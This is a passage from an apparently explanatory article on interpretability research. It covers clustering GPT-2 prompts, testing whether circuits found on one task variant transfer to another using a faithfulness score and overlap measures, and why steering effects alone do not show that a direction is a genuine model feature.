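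One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". The other was to continue a repeated sequence. For GPT-2, the prompts formed seven clusters, none of which mixed the two tasks. In the name task, one cluster consisted mostly of prompts with two people, another of prompts with three, and two others of prompts that used single letters instead of names. The sequence prompts did not separate by the length of the repeated pattern.

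Rai and colleagues then checked whether a circuit found on one set of prompts also worked on another. They measured its faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the whole circuit disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full model.

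Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants across the three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86, only one variant's circuit worked for the other, and in 7, neither did. Clustering largely separated the two variants in those 7 pairs, but in the rest, the circuits found from clusters were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. They therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses about how the model works.

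### Does surface form select the computation?

The comparison between names and letters suggests that surface form can affect how GPT-2 processes a sentence. Replacing "Mary" with a letter leaves the logic of the sentence unchanged, yet GPT-2 placed less weight on some connections and more on others. A model that first converted every sentence into an abstract statement of who gave what to whom could use one circuit for both. However, letters also occur in different contexts from names, so GPT-2 may treat them as a different kind of thing. Adding a third person changes the content of the sentence as well as its form.

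The circuits also overlapped considerably. Among pairs where neither circuit worked for the other variant, the median Jaccard overlap was 0.45. For two circuits of equal size, that is about 62% of each circuit's connections. Surface form therefore seems to change only part of the computation. Some changes in form make little difference, since all three of GPT-2's circuits for the sequence task worked on each other's prompts.

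None of this shows that activation clusters match circuit clusters. Researchers could test this by clustering the same prompts once by activations and once by circuits, then computing the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two clusterings. If letters and names separated in both, the activation clusters would at least correspond to a difference in how the model processes them.

### An effect is not a meaning

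Steering can change the text even if the added direction has no meaning beyond a preference for certain words. Adding $a$ times a direction $d$ to the final activation changes the score of word $z$ by

$$a\,(w_z \cdot d)$$

where $w_z$ is the word's output vector and we ignore the final normalisation. If $d$ is the output vector of "happy" minus that of "sad", adding it makes "happy" more likely relative to "sad". The text may then sound more cheerful, although the direction only contrasts two words. A vector added at a middle layer can work in the same way if no later layer cancels it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise caution that interpretable steering doesn't establish that a direction is one of the model's own features.

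Better evidence would come from effects that a list of words can't explain. Researchers could find a happy–sad direction in one set of stories, add it while the model reads a different story, and ask the model whether the main character will accept an invitation. A change from "no" to "yes" would suggest that the direction influences how the model interprets events, unless it also makes "yes" more likely after unrelated questions. For topic, they could compute the direction from football reports that use "league" and "goalkeeper", then test it on lists that use "striker" and "penalty". The informality features that worked in six languages not used to find them passed a comparable test for style.
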